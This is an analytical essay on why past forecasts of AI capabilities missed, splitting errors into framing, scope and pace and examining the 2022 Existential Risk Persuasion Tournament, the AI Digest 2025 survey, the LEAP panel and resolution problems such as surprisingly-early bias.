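# Decomposing errors in past AI capability forecasts

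## Forecast errors and the parts they can be split into

A forecast of AI capability states in advance what AI systems will be able to do and by when. People have published such forecasts since the 1950s. Many early ones were too vague to check, but recent forecasts often include a number, a deadline and written criteria, and enough of those deadlines have passed for researchers to compare the numbers with what happened. Resolving a forecasting question means deciding its outcome under the stated criteria. The forecast error is the gap between forecast and outcome, and decomposing it means dividing that gap among its causes. A forecasting round is one occasion on which someone asks a group for forecasts, such as one year's survey or one tournament. The purpose of decomposing errors is to correct later forecasts, because if a cause of error recurs from round to round, forecasters can allow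 for it in the next one.

Forecasters in a 2022 tournament clearly underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students write proofs for six hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the four-month tournament, which was about threats to humanity and included a question on the year in which AI would win gold at the Olympiad. The participants included 80 superforecasters (people selected for their excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the domain experts 8.6%, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

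Both numbers were too low, which could have happened in several different ways. One possibility is that the question format distorted a reasonable view. Forecasters answered with years, so analysts presumably read the 2.3% off a curve. On other numerical questions in the tournament, each person gave five percentiles, the lowest being the 5th, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. If the Olympiad question worked the same way, 2.3% is below the lowest percentile for which a typical superforecaster gave a year.

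The forecasters may also have pictured a different achievement. At the 2025 contest, the start-up Harmonic posted computer-checkable proofs for five of the six problems, but its model needed the questions in a special form and took days to solve them, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Students get two sittings of four and a half hours. Whether a performance like Harmonic's counts as gold depends on the question's criteria and how forecasters interpreted them. Or the forecasters may have understood the event but expected AI to improve at mathematics more slowly than it did. They may also have made no mistake, since an event with a true chance of 2.3% happens about once in 43 tries.

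### Where forecasts come from and what form they take

Most forecasts that anyone can now check come from four kinds of source. Of these, surveys of AI researchers reach the most experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the latest large survey gives a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the survey a year before it. Respondents know the field, but the organisers select them for their publications, not for their forecasting skill.

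Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold let anyone forecast and revise their forecasts until the question closes. Because there are no set rounds, someone scoring a platform has to choose which day's forecast to use, and the choice affects the score.

Tournaments and panels recruit a fixed group and ask everyone the same questions. They often include superforecasters, most of whom earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run for the US intelligence community (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The evidence that their skill persists comes from geopolitical questions, so how far it carries over to AI needs testing.

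The last source is individuals who make public predictions. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, bet on the same Olympiad event. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives Yudkowsky's probability as 16%, and Christiano's probability for a narrower claim, that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, as 4%. Predictions like these usually come with reasons, which help later readers work out what went wrong, but people tend to remember the striking ones.

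A forecast from any of these sources takes one of three forms: the probability of an event by a given date, the expected date of an event, or the expected level of capability at a given date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports all three from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. In June 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% probability that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, under a definition based on performance in non-physical jobs. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The experts also expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030.

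In principle, the three forms express the same belief, so someone with one coherent view would give matching answers in all three. If F(t) is the probability that an event has happened by time t, a probability forecast gives F(t) for a fixed t, and a date forecast gives the t at which F(t) reaches a fixed probability, often 50%. A level forecast can also express this belief if the quantity is a best score so far, which can only rise. The best score at time t is at least x exactly when x was first reached by time t, so the two statements have the same probability.

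Forecasts of the same event often differ depending on how the question is framed. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the framing, with the definition held constant, can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. Reported forecasts can also be misread. The panel's median year of 2050 assumes the event happens before 2100, so it doesn't mean an even chance by 2050. Multiplying the published medians, an 80% chance that the event happens before 2100 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if so, gives roughly 40%.

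### Framing, scope, pace and the remainder

A hypothetical example shows how the types of error differ. Suppose a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored, consists of 500 broken computer programs to repair. In January 2024, a panel gives a 10% probability that an AI system will score 90% on it by the end of 2025. A system does so in December 2025. Here are three ways the panel could have arrived at 10%.

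In one version, the organisers had split the panel at random and asked the other half for the date by which a system was as likely as not to have reached 90%. The median answer was October 2025. A group that gives the event an even chance by October cannot sensibly give it 10% by December, and because the split was random, a difference of opinion between the halves is unlikely to explain the gap. The question format produced the low number, which makes this a framing error, meaning an error caused by the wording or format in which someone asked for or reported a forecast.

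Suppose instead that both halves agree on 10%, but the panelists' written comments show that they imagined one attempt per program, with no chance to run the code. The benchmark's rules allowed systems to run tests and try again. Under the rules the panel had in mind, the best system scored 55% at the end of 2025, so the panel was right about the event it was thinking of. It made a scope error, which is an error about what the question covered or about what success on it would imply. A panel would also make a scope error if it forecast the score correctly but wrongly concluded that firms would stop hiring junior programmers once a system reached it.

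In the third version, the panel read the rules correctly and gave consistent answers under both wordings. The best score in January 2024 was 40%. The panel expected it to rise by about 10 points a year, reaching 60% by the deadline, and gave a 10% chance of a much faster rise. The score rose by 25 points a year. This is a pace error, in which a forecast has the right event or quantity but the wrong date, level or growth rate.

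All three versions have the same public record, a forecast of 10% and an outcome of yes. Only evidence from outside that record (the second wording, the comments, the path of the score over time) distinguishes them. A real missed forecast can contain all three errors, and they can partly cancel each other.

Even after all three are accounted for, part of a miss can remain that reflects bad luck rather than a fault in the forecast. If 10% was the best probability anyone could have given in January 2024, such events should still happen one time in ten, and this was one of those times. A single miss can never rule out bad luck. Several misses in the same direction make it less plausible, though by less than it seems if one technical advance caused all of them. In the 2022 tournament, AI also beat expectations on the three other benchmarks that have resolved, so bad luck alone is an unconvincing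 explanation for the Olympiad miss.

Splitting forecast errors into parts is useful because each kind of error has a different remedy. Framing errors call for asking the question differently, or for asking it in several ways and comparing the answers. They can sometimes be fixed without anyone changing their mind about AI, as happened with a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel. The first version presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress, when the panelists had in fact forecast what share of the panel would choose that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after outside criticism, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

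A scope error calls for a better definition of the event. Metaculus has had several questions on Olympiad gold, including one limited to open-source AI and one limited to publicly available language models. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) opened in March 2021. It was still open at least four months after the July 2025 result, and forecasters then put the most likely date around August 2026, according to the list of related questions beside qumeric (2022), *AI wins IOI gold medal*. A forecast of "not before 2026" was therefore wrong for AI in general but could still have been right for open-source AI.

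Pace errors need a better model of progress, such as one that gives more weight to recent growth. The same fix makes forecasts worse when the error came from a misreading. If the repair panel in the second version had responded to its miss by moving all its dates forward, it would have spoiled forecasts that were accurate for the event it had in mind, and it would have carried the misreading into the next round.

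### Earlier attempts to classify the errors

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) is the best-known early attempt to break down errors in AI forecasts, although it classifies predictions rather than errors. It distinguishes four types of prediction (timelines and outcomes, scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field) and six prediction methods, from causal models to non-expert judgement, then diagnoses five famous cases individually. It also summarises a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI, and over a third of the timelines placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates varied about as much as non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively.

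Several of their diagnoses anticipate the three types. In their proposal, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, expected ten people to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in two months. Armstrong and colleagues trace the mistake to informal human concepts that hid how hard the tasks were. This looks like a scope error combined with a pace error. The organisers expected far too much, the opposite of the recent errors. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", where effort brings progress at a fairly predictable rate, from "insight", which needs new ideas. This distinction is an early account of why some pace forecasts fail. Their example of an achievement whose date would be hard to predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

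Nine volunteers judged 172 statements that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 about the year 2009, and 42% of their assessments rated a statement true or weakly true. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 correct in one count and 127 of 147 in another. A gap that wide is about who judges the forecasts and by what criteria, which has to be settled before anyone can analyze the causes of the errors.

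In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts to propose research questions and then rate them. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress received the highest importance rating, 4.62 out of 5 against an average of 3.83. Only eight people rated it, so the ranking is suggestive at best. The resulting research agenda called for a careful evaluation of the questions used on Metaculus and in surveys, and of how they had resolved.

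Much of the later work has been informal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, cites benchmark forecasts from 2021, a follow-up contest for 2023 and a 2022 survey of researchers as evidence that experts keep underestimating AI. The pattern is real, but benchmark forecasts and survey answers about human-level AI can be wrong for quite different reasons, which the account does not separate. Metaculus went further in one respect by analysing all the AI forecasts on its platform for factors that improve or degrade accuracy. Its analysis covers only that platform and also does not split errors by type.

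In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to divide the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, into parts for calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the questions. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) recounts this history. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applied Murphy's split to a language model's predictions on prediction markets, and *Foresight Arena* (2026) applied it to AI forecasting agents. Both papers studied forecasts made by AI, and nobody appears to have published a formal decomposition of several rounds of forecasts about AI progress.

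Part of the reason is a shortage of data. Murphy's method groups forecasts with similar probabilities and compares each group's average with how often the events happened, which requires many resolved questions. Sarma and colleagues (2026) list resolved forecasts among the things the field still lacks. Even with enough of them, the method would not separate the causes of error. A panel that misreads the rules and a panel that underestimates growth can both give 10% to events that happen far more often than that, and the method would show only that both are badly calibrated.

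## Gathering AI forecasts whose outcomes are known

Most forecasts are recorded only as a single number, usually a median or a probability, which is not enough to show why a forecast was wrong. Explaining an error requires a record, for each forecast, of the exact wording of the question, the date of the forecast, the information the organisers supplied, the forecaster's full distribution, the group the forecaster belonged to, the resolution criteria, and the outcome with its source.

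One example is a forecast about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The writer Benjamin Todd made it as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which he joined in August 2025. The forecast and its result come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and the question and its rules come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

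| What to record | Entry for this forecast |
|---|---|
| Wording | "What will be the highest percentage accuracy achieved by an AI model on FrontierMath", with the end of 2026 as one of the dates |
| Date | August 2025 or soon after |
| Information supplied | The best score so far, 19%, and an earlier model's scores at each level of difficulty |
| Distribution | Todd's median was 32%; the panel typically asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles |
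| Group | Panel member, by his own account more bullish than most |
| Resolution criteria | Scores that the research organisation Epoch AI reports for the three original tiers of problems; outside experts decide if it reports none |
| Outcome | 94% by September 2026, according to Todd, with the deadline still to come |

The date of each forecast matters because the best available system can change while a survey is open. In late 2024 the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, was collecting forecasts for 2025 when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the survey with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median from after it was around 10% above.

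Something similar happened to LEAP in spring 2026. Its eighth round, open from 20 April to 11 May, included a question about the 80% time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to all three medians. Only panelists who answered from then on could have known about it.

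Organisers usually supply a recent value to help people forecast, and it can be wrong. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early version of a working paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the organisers now use its midpoint, 4.1%. For a question about jobs, they showed a table that gave a total of 4,530,000 blue-collar workers in May 2024, but its rows add up to about 4,178,000. Anyone who used the printed total would have calculated 11% growth in a year, when the true figure, printed just below the table, was 2.67%. Such errors are easy to forget and may explain part of a miss, so it's worth keeping a copy of the whole questionnaire.

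A record should keep each person's distribution as well as the group's median. The same median can come from people who are all very unsure of the outcome or from two confident groups that expect opposite outcomes. The two cases need different corrections, because only in the second were some people about right. Across the questions in LEAP's first three rounds that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation in forecasts came from individuals being unsure and 51% from experts disagreeing with each other.

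Recording each forecaster's group lets researchers investigate whose forecasts deserve more weight. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. They expect near-term accuracy to indicate whose longer-term forecasts to trust. The first large tournament to test for such a link found little evidence of it.

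### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest with the Olympiad question, required far more work from its participants than the later surveys did. It had four stages. The 169 forecasters began alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an outside study that used the results. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, and participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

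The outside study puts the number of questions at 59 and the Forecasting Research Institute puts it at 172, presumably because the institute counts each deadline or sub-question separately. Of the 172, 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute highlights AI results on the Olympiad and three benchmarks: MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics contests; MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, which consists of questions about long passages of text.

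| Probability given to the outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a benchmark question, each percentage is presumably the share of the group's forecast distribution at or above the score AI reached. If so, the percentages for a group that did not consistently forecast too high or too low would be spread between 0 and 100%, with an average near 50%. All eight percentages are below 50%, and seven are at or below 25%.

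Both groups underestimated AI, but the four misses are not independent, because the same improvement in language models drove them all. At least one other contest also had questions on MATH and MMLU, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scores the tournament's participants on those two benchmarks alongside forecasters from elsewhere.

The tournament's climate technology forecasts erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

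Experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did on all six of these questions. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts' lead on the AI questions might therefore reflect knowledge of AI, or a general optimism about technology that happened to be right in that case. The AI experts and the climate experts were probably different people, so the first explanation remains possible, but six questions are too few to tell which is correct.

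Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that is not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, and it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, both of which favour simple methods. These results don't show how the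 simple methods would have done on the AI questions alone, where the outcome was neither unlikely in hindsight nor slow-moving.

The institute also checked whether forecasters' near-term accuracy correlated with their views about catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. This makes it harder to use near-term accuracy to choose whose long-term forecasts to believe, though 38 questions, few of them about AI, provide little basis for ranking individuals.

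The tournament's main strength is that two groups with different qualifications answered the same questions under the same rules and were paid for accuracy. The institute that ran it also did the scoring, but its reputation did not depend on the forecasts being right. The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. The organisers were interested in threats to humanity, so AI was one subject among several, and most of the questions have later deadlines, with the next batch resolving in 2030.

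### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest's survey collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most came through the publication's posts on X and its monthly newsletter, so they already followed AI closely. Of the 421, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less.

Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for much the same milestone was 2047. Three-quarters of the AI Digest's respondents also gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. These opinions are common among people who work on AI safety but much less common among researchers in general.

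About half the survey covered benchmarks related to AI research and development. The table gives the numbers Epoch AI published. It lists two starting values for benchmarks where o3's results came out while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 is the level of human experts | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
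| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were within 3% of the outcome, one was 7 points too high, and two were about 13 and 20 points too low. The largest miss was on Cybench, partly because many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. These forecasts were far more accurate than those from the 2022 tournament.

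The uncertainty ranges were also well calibrated on average. Respondents could add an 80% interval, meaning a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The share of valid intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, with a simple average of 81% over the five benchmarks. Only about 130 to 150 of the 345 to 380 people who answered each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful forecasters than the rest.

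The 40% median for FrontierMath was close to the outcome partly by luck, because it combines forecasts from before o3, which were much too low, with later ones that were slightly too high. The outcomes are also inexact. RE-Bench has seven tasks, and its final score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which attempted five of them. Epoch AI thinks stronger models might have scored higher, in which case the median would have been too low. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after first publishing its analysis. At 66.3%, the median would have been about 6 points too low instead of 13.

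Results on the other half of the survey were more mixed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's risk rating for cybersecurity would rise and a 65% chance that its rating for model autonomy would, and both did. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, though the median respondent gave that only a 30% chance. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They expected the leading AI companies to have $16 billion of annualised revenue, about half the actual figure.

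Because the respondents chose to take part, the survey is weak evidence of what AI researchers or the public expected. It's more useful as a measure of how accurately one well-informed community answered questions it cared about. The organisers picked questions to track the view that automating AI research will lead to a surge in capabilities. Many readers of the AI Digest had probably thought about these benchmarks already, which gave them an advantage that most of the experts in the 2022 tournament lacked.

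The scorers had ties to what they were scoring. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, and its own tests decided the outcome of the FrontierMath question. The analyst who wrote up the results had publicly forecast in May 2025 that the FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. Reassuringly, the write-up reports this forecast as a mistake and discusses why it happened. The rules and the reasons for each outcome are also public, so readers can check them.

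### Todd's scorecard

Todd's scorecard, published on 24 October 2026, is the most recent of these records and covers about 18 months. It compares his own forecasts, most of them from LEAP, with those of superforecasters, experts, the public and the heads of AI companies.

LEAP's first three rounds surveyed 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The organisers invited highly cited computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers, and paid each expert about $167 per monthly survey, with extra rewards for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Weighting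 the answers to correct for this made no meaningful difference to the results. The questions came from research papers, prediction platforms, statements by AI leaders, the project's advisers and the panelists themselves.

Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it reached 40% before the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had expected 97% in 2030, so his longer-range forecast was more than three years too slow. Most of the panel was less optimistic than Todd. The median expert expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030.

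AI also beat forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a LEAP round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and he reports a score of 53% at the end of 2025.

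The two scores can't both be the best result on the same test at the same date. According to a comment under the institute's post, the hard set had only 15 problems at the time, so each one changed a score by almost 7 points. GPT-5.2 had solved five. A score of 53% would mean eight solved, and the median expert's forecast of 14% meant about two. The makers of the benchmark also replace its problems regularly, so the two scores may come from different sets. The experts' forecast was too low in either case, but the size of the error depends on which score one accepts.

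The forecasts about AI-assisted work were also too low, apparently because the panelists started from a baseline that was too low, even though they overestimated growth. Most of the panel expected the share of work done with AI's help to be 4% at the end of 2025, and Todd reports that it was 5.7%. LEAP had given the panelists a baseline of 2%, so they expected the share to double. From the revised baseline of 4.1% for November 2024, it rose by only about 40%, assuming that the 5.7% comes from the same series. Comparing only the final levels would wrongly attribute the error to pessimism about AI.

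Revenue is a clearer case. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may have been too high. He did better than most of the panel on METR's 80% time horizon. He forecast about 6 hours for the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track.

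The biggest surprise was in mathematics research. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. The median LEAP expert was less far off, giving a 60% chance by 2040 that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve one.

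Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, followed by AI experts, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the company heads predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. He attributes his own misses mainly to doubting that a recent speed-up would last.

Other forecasts support part of this ranking. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, and the public expected less than the experts on most LEAP questions. But in the spring 2026 round of LEAP, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Superforecasters may have adjusted their forecasts after earlier misses, or they may interpret this benchmark differently.

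Company leaders' place in the ranking is the least certain because they didn't answer LEAP's questions. Their predictions come from interviews and essays, often without definitions or probabilities, and someone has to choose which ones to count. For example, Elon Musk said in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which looks much too optimistic. The ranking could change a good deal depending on whether he is left out or given full weight.

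Todd is also a forecaster in his own scorecard, and he chose what went into it. He is not lenient with himself. By his count, three of his forecasts landed within his stated range and two were much too slow, and he judges about half the numbers in an earlier article of his to have been too slow as well. His choice of questions may have affected the results more than his grading did. Several of the forecasts are for the end of 2026, so in October a rising quantity could already have passed its forecast but could not yet have fallen short of it. The scorecard is a good source of individual cases and of numbers to check, but it is weaker evidence for how large the average error was.

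### Why some groups were nearly right

The AI Digest's respondents and the LEAP panel both forecast FrontierMath scores. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest's median forecast for the end of that year was 40%, which was almost exactly right. More than half a year later, Todd, who was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, forecast 32% for a date one year after the AI Digest's target date.

Different starting values may be one reason. After o3's release, the AI Digest survey gave 24% as the current best score, which came from OpenAI's own testing. LEAP gave 19%, which came from Epoch AI's testing of a later model, o4-mini. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%. So LEAP participants saw a lower number than AI Digest respondents had seen months before, although AI had not got worse at mathematics. That could explain a few points of difference, but not a forecast 62 points below the September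 2026 score.

The respondents' opinions about AI probably explain part of the rest. On FrontierMath, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. Over all five benchmarks, though, they were slightly less accurate than respondents who expected such machines later, a difference well within chance (p = 0.39). Whatever date they expected, most respondents followed AI news closely enough to come across the survey in the AI Digest's posts or newsletter.

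Forecasts can also be too bullish. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research within about two years, included many numerical predictions. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the numerical measures in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. An update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. They preferred to average over categories, although averaging over individual predictions would have given their scenario a more favorable 75% from the start.

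Todd puts the figure at 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, but says it was too cautious on revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. A single score for the scenario would hide that it overestimated the pace of benchmark progress and underestimated revenue.

Timing probably explains more of the disagreement than any of this. The AI Digest's questions resolved at the end of 2025, and Todd's two large misses had deadlines a year later. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 24% to about 41% between o3's release and the end of 2025, and then to 94% in about nine months of 2026. The second gain was about three times as large and took less time. The AI Digest's respondents were asked to forecast only the slower period, so their success does not show that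 they would have foreseen the faster one. The AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026, and its results can be used to check this.

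## Deciding outcomes and removing selection effects

The AI Digest's survey asked for the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025. Epoch AI had to revise that score from 66.3% to 72.6%, although it should have been easy to look up. The comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market that adopted the survey's rules, help explain the revision. The rules accepted any AI system that had no unfair advantage over the human testers and cost no more than paying a person to do the same tasks.

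Traders disagreed about which version of the benchmark counted. After the July 2025 changes, the maintainers reported scores on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Eli Lifland, who helped organise the survey, at first wanted to use the original, if necessary by estimating a score. The two versions can give quite different scores. In one trader's comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26–28% on the original and about 36% on the revised version, while an OpenAI agent scored up to 36% on the original and about 31% on the revised one. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a scorecard for the *AI 2027* scenario, needed a correction because it had compared a forecast about the original with a score on the revised version.

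Traders also disagreed about whether to count agents that explore ten possible continuations of a task and then choose one. The rules barred grading several attempts and keeping the best, because the human testers had only one attempt. One trader argued that these agents were acceptable because they choose without seeing the grades. The comments suggest that an agent of this kind scored 72.6% and a model working more or less alone scored 66.3%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the human testers, who were computer science students, completed 72.4% of the original tasks. By the end of 2025, AI had therefore either just passed the students or fallen six points short, depending on which score one accepts.

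The starting value has to follow the same rules as the outcome, which wasn't always the case in this survey. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, but that was the best of five attempts. The organisers didn't count it, because a human engineer can't use the hidden tests to find out which of five repairs works. By their rules, the best score at the end of December 2024 was 62%, and it rose by 19 points in 2025, to 80.9%. Someone who started from 71.7% and gave the median forecast of 88% expected a rise of 16 points. Respondents who did this forecast too high a score because they started from one that was too high, not because they expected too much progress.

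A best score is also only the best that someone measured, published and brought to the organisers' attention. The survey gave 35% as the record on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The strongest models may not have been tested on RE-Bench by the deadline, so the recorded outcome of 1.13 is best read as a minimum. Missing tests can only lower the recorded best score, so they make forecasts look more bullish than they were.

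Some questions refer to something that no longer exists by the deadline. The survey included questions on whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas, but in April 2025 the company replaced the framework that defined the ratings. The new one doesn't track persuasion and treats biological and chemical risks differently. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the questions on persuasion and on biological and chemical risks would both resolve as ambiguous. In its final results, Epoch AI voided only the persuasion question and counted the other as a yes.

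That choice nearly doubles the forecasters' Brier score. With the median probabilities (60%, 65% and 30%), the score is 0.14 if the chemical and biological question is void and 0.26 if it counts as a yes. Answering 50% to every question would give 0.25. Arguably the persuasion question had an answer too. The question was whether OpenAI would report a "High" rating by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reported none, so on a literal reading the answer would be no and the score for all four questions would be 0.23.

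### Surprisingly-early bias

Questions that are still open distort the record less visibly than voided ones. If an event can happen at any time before a deadline, scorers can record a yes on the day it happens but must wait for the deadline to record a no. Until then, the scored questions include events that came early and leave out those still pending. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, named this distortion and showed that it affects even a perfect forecaster.

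Lehmann simulated 100,000 independent events, each with its own bell-shaped distribution of possible dates and its own randomly chosen deadline, all within one long period. An imaginary forecaster knew every distribution and stated, at the start, the true probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann checked the record at ten evenly spaced moments, each time using only the outcomes known by then. At the first nine moments, events had happened more often than the forecaster had said. At the tenth, when every deadline had passed, the forecasts matched the frequencies almost exactly.

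The effect also appears in real data. Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts from Metaculus on 2,018 events whose outcomes were known in August 2024. Only 35 of the events had a scheduled date later than that. One question was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including the 35 events raised how often events happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points (p < 0.01). Most of this increase arises because all 35 are yeses. If about 30% of the other events happened, adding 35 yeses raises the overall share by about 1.2 points.

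The bias can be larger where more questions have distant deadlines. Researchers often test AI forecasting systems on old questions from prediction platforms. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one of these datasets and 10% in another had resolved early. Knowing that a question resolved early lets a system work out the answer. For example, if a question asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and it has already resolved in 2035, the answer must be yes.

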